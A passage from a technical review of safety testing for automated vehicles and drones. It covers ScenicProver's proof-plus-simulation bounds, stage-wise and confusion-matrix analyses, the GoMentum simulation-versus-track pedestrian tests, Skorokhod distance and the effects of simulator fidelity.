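*Part-X* (2021) instead divides the search space into regions and fits a separate statistical model of the robustness value to each. It uses these models to estimate the probability that scenes violate the specification, and it can also evaluate tests that another falsifier chose. The estimate depends on how well the models fit, and they could fit poorly where the robustness value drops abruptly, as it did between 25 and 27 mph in the first braking study.

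### Proofs for some scenes, simulations for the rest

ScenicProver samples independent scenes from a Scenic program. Engineers write a contract for each component of the vehicle. For example, a laser sensor's contract may assume clear weather and guarantee an accurate distance. A run satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption is false.

Engineers can support a contract with tests, a proof or an outside assumption. Tests give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method. A proof, written in Lean 4 so that a computer can check each step, establishes the contract for every possible run. The translation to Lean works only for simple components that use arithmetic, minimums, maximums and rounding but no loops, such as a safety filter but not a neural network. For an outside assumption, such as a manufacturer's guarantee,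 the engineer enters a probability and a confidence level.

ScenicProver then combines the contracts. If one holds in at least a share p₁ of runs and another in at least p₂, both hold in at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is true even if the components tend to fail together. For instance, if the sensors fail in at most 4% of runs and the brakes in at most 1%, then at least one of them fails in at most 5% of runs, and any overlap only lowers the total. But the two pieces of evidence must be independent, because ScenicProver multiplies their confidences. Both probabilities must also refer to the same scenes, so a figure for brakes on dry roads can't be added to one for sensors in snow.

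The main saving comes from an operation Vin and colleagues call the weak merge. Engineers prove a contract for some conditions and test it only in the others. ScenicProver draws a scene and checks from its starting parameters whether the proof applies. If it does, ScenicProver counts the scene as a pass without simulating it.

Suppose a proof covers 35% of scenes. If 1,000 simulations in the other 65% produce no failure, the failure probability there is below 0.69% with 99.9% confidence. The limit for all scenes is

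0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.69% ≈ 0.45%

Without the proof, the tester would need about 1,540 clean simulations for the same limit. The saving is proportional to the share of scenes that the proof covers, so a limit of one in a million remains hard to reach. Even with a proof for 99% of scenes, the tester would still need about 69,000 simulations.

### A car with three simulated distance sensors

In the braking study, one car follows another and must always stay more than 5 m behind it. The following car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and a filter takes the median of the three readings. If two readings are accurate, the median is too, because it equals one of them or lies between them.

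The sensors are simple models that add errors to the true distance. The simulated radar sometimes reports too large a distance, more often when the car ahead is narrow. The laser sometimes reports too small a distance in conditions such as rain and snow. The camera adds a little random noise. The study therefore uses no images or perception neural network, and its figures don't describe any real sensor.

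The argument for the whole car rests on these claims:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance correct to within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed |
| Laser | Distance correct to within 0.1 m in two of the weather settings | Assumed |
| Speedometer | Speed exactly correct | Assumed |
| Median filter | Output follows the median formula | Proved in Lean |
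| Safety filter | Full braking command whenever the measured distance is too short | Proved in Lean |
| Brakes | Full command slows the car by a fixed amount per time step | Assumed with 99% probability |

Another Lean proof shows that the car keeps its distance if the distance reading, the speedometer, the safety filter and the brakes all meet their guarantees. The proof assumes that the car starts from a standstill at a sufficient distance. It also assumes that the car ahead never slows faster than the tested car can, so it doesn't cover a case where the car ahead hits a wall and stops abruptly.

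The radar and laser guarantees both apply in about 35% of scenes. ScenicProver counted those scenes as passes and simulated only the rest, for eight hours. Vin and colleagues compared this with a baseline that tested all scenes, also for eight hours.

| | Baseline | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Scenes counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,876 |
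| Scenes with a wrong distance reading | 220 | 197 |
| Lower bound for correct distance readings | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last line is one percentage point below the line above it because the brakes may fail in 1% of runs. It holds with 99.8% confidence, the product of 99.9% for the tests and 99.9% for the brakes. With the sensor guarantees, ScenicProver exceeded the baseline's eight-hour result in 15 minutes.

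The baseline simulations checked only the distance readings, although Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as testing the system as a monolith. For the controller and the brakes, the baseline used the same proof and assumption as the other analysis. Both analyses therefore count every run with a reading more than 0.1 m wrong as a possible violation. This includes runs with a 0.2 m error when the next car is 50 m ahead, even though such an error would hardly affect the drive. A test that checked whether the car came within 5 m might well have given a higher bound than either analysis.

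The counts also cast doubt on the sensor guarantees, which cover about a third of scenes. If the simulated sensors had met them, all 220 of the baseline's scenes with wrong readings would have been among the other 2,370 or so, a rate of about 9%. In the second analysis, the rate under the same conditions was 5.4%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The baseline's data put the probability of correct readings below about 95%, with 99.9% confidence, while the second analysis puts it above 95.59%.

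The most likely explanation is that the simulated radar or laser also made mistakes where the analysis assumed they would not, although the two runs may have differed in some other way. If the sensors did make such mistakes, 94.59% is not a valid bound even for the simulated car. The counts would be consistent with an error rate of 7% or 8% in the covered scenes, and simulating 100 of those scenes would almost certainly have revealed errors. Lean cannot detect a false assumption because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

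### A drone between a wall and the ground

The drone study has a fairer baseline because its simulations tested the whole drone. An inspection drone flies beside a wall and must stay more than 1 m from both the wall and the ground. It starts at least 5.5 m from the wall and 5 m above the ground.

The drone estimates its position using satellite navigation and visual-inertial odometry, which combines camera images with motion sensor data. Vin and colleagues assumed that satellite navigation is accurate to within 0.3 m when reception is good, and that odometry is equally accurate when the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also assumed that the drone follows its commands within known limits if the crosswind is at most 5 m/s and the vertical wind at most 2 m/s.

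For each obstacle, the software uses the shorter of the two estimated distances. It subtracts 3.2 from that distance in metres to get the maximum approach speed in metres per second, which is capped at 2 m/s towards the wall and 1.5 m/s towards the ground. At 4.2 m from the wall, for example, the drone may approach at up to 1 m/s, and at 3.2 m it must stop approaching. Lean proofs show that the drone is safe with this software if all the assumptions about sensors and wind hold.

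| | Whole-drone testing | With proofs and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Scenes counted as passes without simulation | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound on the probability of success | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Both bounds come from eight hours of simulation and hold with 99.9% confidence. The proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the scenes, so the upper bound on the failure probability fell by about half, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

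The absence of failures is not surprising. With poor reception, the satellite position can be wrong by up to 1.5 m. A drone that stops approaching at a measured 3.2 m is then about 1.7 m from the wall, which leaves 0.7 m for wind and delayed reactions. The true failure probability may be far below 0.19%, but at about 17 seconds per simulation, establishing a limit of one in a million would take one such computer about 3.6 years without the proofs and 1.7 years with them.

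Writing the proofs has become much easier. Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the braking study by hand, which took significant time. Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, a system of similar complexity, in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contracts and Lean checks the proof, so a faulty AI-written proof would not pass.

### Splitting a long drive into stages

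ScenicProver divides the work by component and by condition. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) divided it by time in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*. They split a long scenario into shorter ones and used the end states of each as starting states for the next.

In the first test, one car followed another along a road to an intersection, where the leading car turned left, turned right or went straight on with equal probability. The second car used camera images to estimate the leading car's distance and direction, and had to stay between 5 and 15 m behind it. A box in one of nine colours stood beyond the intersection. The image processing could mistake the box for the leading car only if the box was black.

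Ordinary testing simulates the whole drive each time, including the first stretch, where nothing ever went wrong. Yalcinkaya and colleagues simulated this stretch 76 times and saved the final positions and orientations of both cars. They then simulated the three routes from these saved states.

| Stage | Simulations | Share that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Road to the intersection | 76 | 100% |
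| Left turn | 187 | 91% |
| Straight on | 70 | 90% |
| Right turn | 50 | 88% |

The three routes are equally likely, so the estimate for the whole drive is 1.00 × (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88) / 3, or about 90%. Simulating the whole drive 639 times gave 88%. The divided analysis needed about a quarter as many simulation steps and took two hours instead of six. In a second test, with a wall or oil barrels on an additional first stretch, the two methods gave 73% and 69%. Dividing the drive also showed where the car had trouble, since it met the requirement in only 63% of the simulations with the wall.

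These figures are estimates, not lower bounds. For the right turn, 88% of 50 runs is compatible with a true value from about 76% to 95%. The researchers stopped simulating a stage when the average end state had stabilised, which doesn't guarantee an accurate failure rate. The 187 left-turn simulations started from the end states of 76 earlier runs, so some shared a starting state, and an error margin that treated all 187 as independent would be too narrow.

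Multiplying the stages' probabilities is correct only if the saved state contains everything from the first stage that can affect the second. A state with only positions and orientations leaves out speed, for example. Suppose the second car arrives 8 m behind the first, closing at 6 m/s, and can reduce the closing speed by 4 m/s every second. The gap shrinks by 4.5 m before the speeds match, leaving 3.5 m, which violates the requirement. If the next simulation starts both cars at the same speed, the gap stays at 8 m and the run passes. Omitting the tracker's memory causes the same problem, because a car that has just lost an object at the end of one stage would start the next with a fresh tracker.

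The requirement must also be memoryless, meaning that a program can check each moment separately. A minimum distance meets this condition, but "stop for two seconds at the sign" doesn't if the stop extends over two stages. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024) says that such requirements call for an efficient way to store the state of the specification, along with other parameters of the environment, with each end state, and leaves this to future work.

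### Replacing the network with a table of its errors

Another way to run fewer simulations is to measure the network's errors once and calculate their effect. The usual measure is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each possible answer for each true state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) used such tables to build a Markov chain of the whole vehicle. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability that the vehicle meets its specification. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) did this for TaxiNet with 11,108 test images.

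*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* refined the TaxiNet analysis by making separate tables for bright and dark images. It divided the aircraft's position across the runway into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, and its heading into three bands of about 23°. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network classified 499 dark images correctly but misclassified 621 others as turned to the same side.

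For each true state, the calculation looks up the probability of each network output, then computes how the controller would steer in response and where the aircraft would be one step later. The aircraft has failed if it strays more than 8 m from the centreline or points more than 35° away from it. The table gives the worst-case failure probability over two periods of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts centred and straight.

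| Light in the two periods | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The probabilities for each period cannot simply be multiplied, because the first period affects where the aircraft starts the second. A small example from the same paper has two safe states, called here "centred" and "near the edge". A centred aircraft has a 10% chance of failing in one period, a 20% chance of ending near the edge and a 70% chance of staying centred. An aircraft that starts near the edge has a 20% chance of failing. For an aircraft that starts centred, the failure probability over two periods is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 21%, whereas two independent periods with a 10% risk would give 19%. The method carries the full set of probabilities from one period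 to the next, much as Yalcinkaya and colleagues carried forward their saved states.

It can also cover drives in which the order of light and dark is unknown. If each period, bright or dark, has a risk of at most ε and ends with the aircraft in a state that satisfies the starting condition, the risk over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright periods with ε = 1%, the limit after ten periods is 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the study found a suitable starting condition with ε = 30.6%, which limits the risk to 52% after two periods and 97% after ten. These limits are loose, and according to the study, its models are too coarse for the probabilities to be taken at face value. Comparisons within the model are more useful. In a second case, a simulated race car failed in 34% of drives with four left turns in a row but only 7% of drives with four right turns.

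The independence assumption here is that the network's errors depend only on the current state and the light, not on its previous errors. The last row of the TaxiNet table shows what happens when such an assumption is wrong. The pooled model samples the light again at every step and gives a failure probability of 31%. In reality, the light stays much the same from one step to the next, so the risk is 3% on a bright day and 55% in the dark.

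Separate tables solve this problem for light but not for other lasting causes of error, such as a wet runway or skid marks. When these are present, treating the errors as independent makes a long series of them look much too unlikely, as with the error model for YOLOv3. The wide bands make this worse, because an aircraft may stay for many steps in a part of a band where the network performs worse than its average for that band.

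*The missing link* describes a similar case on the road. Rain or snow can make a car misjudge an oncoming vehicle's position in image after image. The car then miscalculates the other vehicle's speed and turns left in front of it. The paper proposes a separate formula for each condition to convert the error rate for single images into a limit for whole sequences. Nobody has worked out such formulas for most confusion-matrix models. Mitra and colleagues note that many verification methods treat perception as memoryless, and they list models that account for sequences of images as future work.

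## A hesitating pedestrian: the same tests in simulation and on a real track

ScenicProver's bounds apply to a simulated car and a simulated drone. Finding out how far such results carry over to a real vehicle requires running the same tests in simulation and in the real world. Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with LG Electronics and the motoring association AAA at GoMentum Station, a test track in California. The real car ran version 3.5 of Apollo, the Baidu software that Piazzoni and colleagues had tested with injected errors. A dummy replaced the pedestrian, and LG's SVL simulator contained a digital copy of the track.

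### A pedestrian who stops halfway

In the scenario, a pedestrian starts to cross the road in front of the car, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program left three parameters open:

- how long the pedestrian waits before setting off
- how far they walk before they stop
- how long they hesitate

The hesitation makes the scenario difficult even for a car that detects the pedestrian in every image. At 1.5 m/s, a pedestrian crosses a 3 m lane in two seconds. One who stops in the middle for two seconds takes four, and a car at 8 m/s travels 16 m during the stop. The car cannot tell from the pedestrian's movement whether they will stop, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

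The requirement was G(dist > 2.5), where "dist" is the distance in metres from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. An ordinary saloon is nearly 5 m long and less than 2 m wide. A pedestrian 2.5 m from its centre therefore has more than a metre of space if beside the car but is at the bumper if straight ahead, so a run can satisfy the requirement and still be a near miss.

The team ran 1,294 simulated tests, and 2% of them, or about 26, violated the requirement. With three parameters, that is equivalent to a grid of about 11 values per parameter, which is reasonably dense. The 2% applies only to the parameter ranges the team chose.

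### Seven tests for the track

A track test needs a crew, a safety driver and someone to reset the dummy, so the team could repeat only a few of the simulated tests. They used the robustness value to choose seven. Some had failed in simulation, some had narrowly passed with a value just above zero, and the rest had passed by a wide margin.

The marginal tests are useful because a small difference between the simulator and the track can change their results. If the team had chosen only clear failures and clear passes, the simulator would probably have looked more accurate than it is.

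The team ran the seven tests 23 times in total on the track:

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Passed (marginal or safe) | 1 | 14 | 15 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car hit the dummy.

The simulation clearly helped the team choose track tests. If 2% of randomly chosen tests were unsafe on the track as well, the team would have needed about 250 runs to see five unsafe ones, but they saw five in eight runs. Nobody knows the true rate on the track, but it would have to be very high for random selection to work as well.

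### What 23 runs can support

The percentages are 62.5% for the simulated failures and 93.3% for the simulated passes. Both are very uncertain, with 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals of 24% to 91% and 68% to 99.8%, respectively.

The difference between the two rows is harder to explain by chance. If the simulation and track results were unrelated, there would be only about a 0.9% chance that at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among the eight simulated failures.

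But this calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, when they were repetitions of only seven different tests. If a test is dangerous on the track for a reason the simulator doesn't include, all its repetitions are likely to go wrong. Counting each test only once makes the evidence much weaker. Even if the tests that failed in simulation had been exactly the most dangerous ones on the track, chance would produce such a match at least one time in 35. The experiment therefore supports the claim that simulated failures are more likely to be real ones, but it can't establish how much more likely.

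Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence arises when a simulator is more benign than reality and doesn't expose real failures. On the track there were three apparent false alarms in eight runs and one apparent case of false confidence in 15.

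One in 15 scenes that pass in simulation is unsafe on the track, and far more scenes pass than fail. If the rates in the table applied to 1,000 simulated scenes, 20 would fail in simulation, and about 12 of those would be unsafe on the track. Of the 980 that passed, about 65 would be unsafe. The simulation would therefore have passed about five out of six dangerous scenes.

This is probably too pessimistic, because the team deliberately included marginal tests, which are more likely to go wrong than a typical pass. However, the passes would contribute fewer dangerous scenes than the failures only if less than about 1.3% of them were unsafe. To show that with 95% confidence, the team would have needed about 230 track runs of randomly chosen passes, all of them safe.

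Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. They call for collections of paired runs that report all four cells of such a table and separate routine scenes from those close to the pass mark.

### The same test at 3.40 m and 14.38 m

Repeating a test on the track didn't reproduce its result. In one of the seven tests, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian ranged from 3.40 m to 14.38 m across runs. Both distances satisfy the requirement, but their robustness values are +0.90 and +11.88. A team that ran this test only once could have classed it as either marginal or very safe.

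A spread of 11 m is too large for small measurement errors to explain directly, but small differences may have led the car to make different decisions. The car stops well short of the crossing if its planner predicts early that the pedestrian will be in the way, but drives on and has to brake close to them if the planner predicts, a moment later in the pedestrian's walk, that the road will be clear. A delay of a few tenths of a second in the dummy's start or in the car's processing might be enough to change which prediction the planner makes.

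The simulated runs also varied, though less. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports the same problem in another group's pedestrian tests, which also ran Apollo in the SVL simulator. Many failures were not completely reproducible with identical inputs and settings, and one of the main reasons was that Apollo is not deterministic. The simulator also became slower and less responsive as the number of tests grew.

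*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several widely used simulators don't produce the same run every time, even with a fixed random seed, and names concurrency as a contributing cause. When several programs run at the same time, the order in which they finish can change. If the perception component finishes just before the planner starts its next cycle in one run and just after it in another, the planner uses an older image in the second run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining several simulators and prioritizing tests on which they agree.

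This variation also makes falsification less reliable. Suppose a scene leads to a violation in 30% of its runs. A search that simulates the scene once will miss the danger 70% of the time, and an engineer who reruns a counterexample once will wrongly dismiss it equally often. Running each scene five times would reduce the chance of missing the danger to 17%, but would require five times as many simulations. The seven track tests averaged about three runs each, which would still leave a 34% chance of missing it. Some of the three apparent false alarms may therefore be scenes that are dangerous in reality but happened to go well in the track runs.

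Repeating the whole experiment with the original software has also become harder, because LG suspended active development of the SVL simulator on 1 January 2022.

### One missed pedestrian in six unsafe runs

The team looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe track runs.

| Where the failure occurred | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Perception | 1 |
| Prediction | 1 |
| Planning | 4 |

The perception failure caused the collision. The car failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. At 5 m/s, it travelled at least 5 m in that time, twice the distance the requirement allows. In the other five runs, the prediction component had misjudged where the pedestrian would go or the planner had chosen an unsafe path or speed, so the team did not hold perception responsible.

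A crash or near miss that a whole-system search finds therefore need not come from a misdetection. Engineers who retrained the network after each of these six runs would have worked on the wrong component in five of them. The one perception failure was also the only run that ended in a collision, so the number of failures a component causes does not show how much harm it causes. Six runs are too few to rank the components by harm.

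Simulated accidents with a later version of Apollo show a similar pattern. Of seven accidents with Apollo 7.0 analysed in *ROCAS* (2024), five came from planning, one from prediction and one from perception. The analysis linked the planning and prediction accidents to individual configuration settings, such as the distance at which the planner yields to another vehicle. If engineers know which setting to change, changing it takes much less work than retraining a network.

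Larger-scale evidence comes from end-to-end planners, which output a planned path instead of steering commands. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined four planners that also output the objects they detect. They ran the planners on recorded drives and collected the cases in which the planned path would have led to a collision. In 71% to 85% of those cases, the planner had detected the object but still planned a path that would hit it. It had failed to detect the object in only 10.6% to 20.7%. The remaining cases involved objects such as debris, which the analysis did not classify.

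These shares understate the role of perception somewhat. Xiong and colleagues counted an object as detected if the planner placed it within 2 m of its true position, but an error of that size can make a blocked path appear clear or a clear path appear blocked. They also accepted a truck labelled as a car. For one planner, requiring the correct class would raise the share of undetected objects to 32.4%. The drives were also recordings, so the planner had no chance to correct its path in the next image.

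Assigning each failure to one component is a simplification. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports that the cause was often a chain of failures. In one simulated collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path around them, then lost them for a few images and planned a new path as if the road were empty. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid them. The first error was in perception, but the collision might have been prevented if the planner had kept the pedestrian in memory for half a second. In another case, Apollo detected a pedestrian only at close range, slowed down in time and then followed them off its route instead of waiting for them to pass.

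In a simulator, engineers can test whether a perception error caused a bad plan by rerunning the same moment with perfect perception, as in the taxiing study. They can't do this on a track, where they have to work from what the car recorded. A brief perception error several seconds before a bad plan is easy to overlook in those recordings.

### Measuring the gap between two runs

Comparing only whether runs were safe or unsafe can hide large differences, since the car may stop 14 m from the pedestrian in one safe run and 3 m away in another. Fremont and colleagues therefore also measured how far apart the recorded trajectories were.

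Measuring the largest difference in position at any one moment exaggerates the effect of small delays. Suppose a car stands still, drives 20 m at 10 m/s and stops. It sets off after 1 second in the simulation and after 2.1 seconds on the track.

| Time (s) | Position in simulation (m) | Position on the track (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
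| 4 | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The largest difference is 11 m, although the car made exactly the same movement and only started 1.1 seconds later.

The Skorokhod distance allows for this. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, used it to compare models of control systems. Before comparing two runs, x and y, we may stretch or compress the timeline of one of them, as long as the order of events stays the same. Such a change is called a retiming, r. Each retiming has two costs: the largest shift in time, and the largest difference in position that remains after the shift. The larger of the two counts, and the Skorokhod distance is the smallest result that any retiming can achieve:

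distance = min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(r(t)) − y(t)| )

In the example, shifting the track run by 1 second leaves a delay of 0.1 seconds, or 1 m at 10 m/s, so the time shift and the position gap both count as 1. A smaller shift would leave a gap of more than 1 m, and a larger shift would itself count as more than 1. The Skorokhod distance is therefore 1, compared with 11 for the moment-by-moment measure.

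Retiming can't remove a real difference in where the car goes. If the car on the track stopped 6 m farther along, at 26 m, the distance would be at least 6 however the timeline was stretched, because the simulated car never passes 20 m.

The Skorokhod distance mixes seconds and metres. In the example, one second counts as much as one metre, but testers can choose different weights, which changes the result. A Skorokhod distance is meaningful only in comparison with others that use the same weights.

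Fremont and colleagues measured distances of 5 to 11 between the track runs and the corresponding simulations, and 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same test. The smallest track-to-simulation distance exceeded the largest distance between two simulations, so random variation in the simulator doesn't explain the difference. With equal weights for seconds and metres, a simple delay of a second or two doesn't explain a distance of 5 either, because the retiming would have removed the delay.

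### From a gap to a guarantee

Deshmukh and colleagues proved that if one run satisfies a requirement, any run less than δ away from it in Skorokhod distance satisfies a loosened version of that requirement. The amount of loosening depends on δ. This property matters for safety arguments.

For the pedestrian test, suppose the recorded quantity is the distance between the car and the pedestrian. If the simulated run satisfies G(dist > 2.5), the track run is certain to satisfy

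G(dist > 2.5 − δ)

With a gap of 1, a simulated pass guarantees a distance greater than 1.5 m on the track. With a gap of 5, it guarantees only a distance greater than −2.5 m, which is true of every run, even one in which the car hits the dummy. The gaps that the team measured were so large that a simulated pass gave no guarantee about the distance on the track.

Testers can turn the calculation round and demand more of the simulation:

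| Gap between the runs | Distance guaranteed on the track by a simulated pass at 2.5 m | Distance needed in simulation to guarantee 2.5 m on the track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 4 | none | 6.5 m |
| 5 | none | 7.5 m |
| 11 | none | 13.5 m |

At a gap of 11, the simulated car would have to stay at least 13.5 m from the pedestrian throughout. A car can hardly do that while passing a crossing, so a search with this requirement would report almost every scene as a failure.

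In the second row, repeated simulations of one test differed by up to 4. With a difference that large, a passing simulation doesn't guarantee that the next simulation of the same scene will avoid a collision. Engineers would have to reduce the variation in Apollo and the simulator as well as the difference between the simulator and the track.

Requirements with deadlines also loosen in time. A window from a to b seconds becomes one from a − 2δ to b + 2δ. In the taxiing study, the aircraft had ten seconds to reach the centreline. A pass in simulation would guarantee only that it gets there within 12 seconds at a gap of 1, or within 20 seconds at a gap of 5. The permitted distance from the centreline would also grow, from 1.5 m to 2.5 m at a gap of 1 and to 6.5 m at a gap of 5.

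Even if all the measured gaps were small, we could not transfer a guarantee to runs that nobody has driven, because the theorem applies to two particular runs whose distance we know. To do so, we would need an upper limit on the gap for every scene in the scenario program. Tests give only a lower limit on the largest gap, since the next scene may have a larger one. Deshmukh and colleagues look for the largest gap with a search much like falsification. An algorithm runs both systems on the same input, measures the distance and picks a new input that might increase it. They do this with two computer models, but with a real car every step of the search would require a drive on the track.

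Even two computer models can produce surprisingly different results. In one case study, the models differed only in the numerical method for solving the equations of motion, yet their results deviated enough to invalidate a requirement on how quickly the system settles.

For these reasons, Fremont and colleagues concluded that simulation alone could not yet provide guarantees for the real car. The theorem's worst-case form is hard to satisfy, and a weaker guarantee may be more realistic for a car that behaves differently on each run. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) extends the comparison to systems whose runs vary randomly. Testers then compare two distributions of runs instead of two individual runs, but three track runs per test are far too few to estimate the track distribution.

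Recorded traffic provides more test scenes than a track. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) presents an algorithm that takes a scenario program describing a simulated failure and searches labelled recordings of real drives for matching scenes. Engineers can then run the perception component on the real sensor data from those scenes. For the collision at GoMentum, this could show whether the network also misses real pedestrians who stop halfway. It would reveal much less about the four planning failures, because the car in a recording doesn't brake or steer in response to the software under test.

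## How the results depend on the fidelity of the simulator

The GoMentum tests showed that simulation results can be misleading in two ways. Engineers may spend effort on a failure that would not happen in reality, or they may trust a scene that passed in simulation and miss a real safety problem.

False alarms are also easier to discover than hidden failures, because each one comes with a particular scene that engineers can rebuild on a track or look for in recorded data. A hidden failure looks like any of the thousands of other passing runs. TaxiNet performed erratically in the afternoon until the team switched off the shadows in X-Plane, so no search algorithm could have found the problem in a simulator that didn't draw shadows.

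### Why a search steers towards flaws in the simulator

A sampler uses only the robustness value, which is equally low whether a crash comes from a weakness in the vehicle or a fault in the graphics. Suppose that in 1% of scenes, the sun is low and the simulator draws dark cars without visible outlines, so the network always misses them and the vehicle always crashes. In another 4% of scenes, a genuine weakness in the network causes a crash one time in four.

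In random tests, the two problems cause equally many crashes, so half of the crashes are false alarms. If a sampler runs equal numbers of scenes from the two groups, the graphics fault causes four out of five crashes. A cross-entropy sampler then raises the probability of scenes like those that crashed, so it chooses low sun even more often. Engineers who notice the fault can exclude low sun, but this also excludes any genuine failures that low sun causes.

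For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop and test automated vehicles at nine companies in six countries. One of them noted that critical scenarios generated by optimisation algorithms or AI can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving.

Testing a system in the simulator where it learned to drive can also hide its failures. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested seven driving models in CARLA on pairs of routes with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair had a standard CARLA scenario and the other an altered version, for example with an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes. When a wall with a full-size picture of a road blocked the way, the scores of the four strongest models fell from near-perfect to zero.

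The models had learned recurring patterns in CARLA instead of general concepts such as "obstacle". Perception explains only part of this, because one model that receives the true object positions still fell from 85% to 58%. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't argue that their results transfer directly to real roads. But a search that uses only the standard objects could easily have missed these weaknesses.

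### Images, brakes and other drivers

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and poor in another. Its images may differ from those of a real camera, its cars may brake or steer differently from real ones, and its other drivers may behave in ways that no real driver would. How much each difference matters depends on the claim the test is supposed to support.

| Claim | What the simulator has to reproduce |
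|---|---|
| The network misses traffic cones in front of an orange car | The camera images |
| The miss makes the vehicle crash | The images, the timing of the software, and the vehicle's brakes, steering and tyres |
| Such crashes happen once in a million drives | All of these, plus how often such scenes occur and how other road users react |

The claim about the cones depends on images that are realistic in every respect that affects the network's output, and nobody has a complete list of those respects. It does not require a model of the brakes.

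Vehicle dynamics matter once the claim includes a crash. A simulated car that travels at 20 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 35 m to stop. If the real car brakes at only 7 m/s², it needs 39 m. When the network first detects an obstacle at 37 m, the simulated car stops 2 m short but the real one hits the obstacle at about 17 km/h, so the simulation would miss this crash even if its images were perfect.

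Simulated road users that don't react to the tested car can cause false alarms. Some tests replay recorded traffic, in which every driver repeats what they did in the recording. If the tested car brakes where the original car drove on, the recorded car behind it keeps its speed and runs into it. According to *AETHER* (2026), which presents a simulator with reactive road users, replay tests systematically misattribute collisions to the planner under test. This is a particular problem for claims about phantom objects, because the main danger of braking for one on a highway is a rear-end collision.

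The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed thought that a simulator adequate for planning or control may be unsuitable for perception. Two of them named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce. One of the two also pointed out that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the vehicle's computer. A search that runs the original version therefore tests a slightly different network from the one in the car.

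The interviewees described no established method for deciding when a scenario is realistic enough. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through convenience sampling, mainly from their own contacts, so the study can't show how common these views are in the industry.

### One small car in four kinds of test

Researchers have to change one kind of fidelity at a time to find out which matters most. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a Donkey Car, a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor.

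| Test setting | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

In the two hybrid settings, the real car drove around an indoor track while motion-capture cameras recorded its position 100 times a second. The simulator moved a virtual copy of the car to the same position and rendered what the sensors would register there.

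The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network, trained on real images of the first test room, that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system used the depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. Its perception component was a fixed clustering algorithm, not a neural network.

Neither system failed in any setting with two obstacles on straight stretches of track. To make the layout harder, the researchers put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. They also tested both systems in a second room with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a more cluttered background. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure.

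| | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
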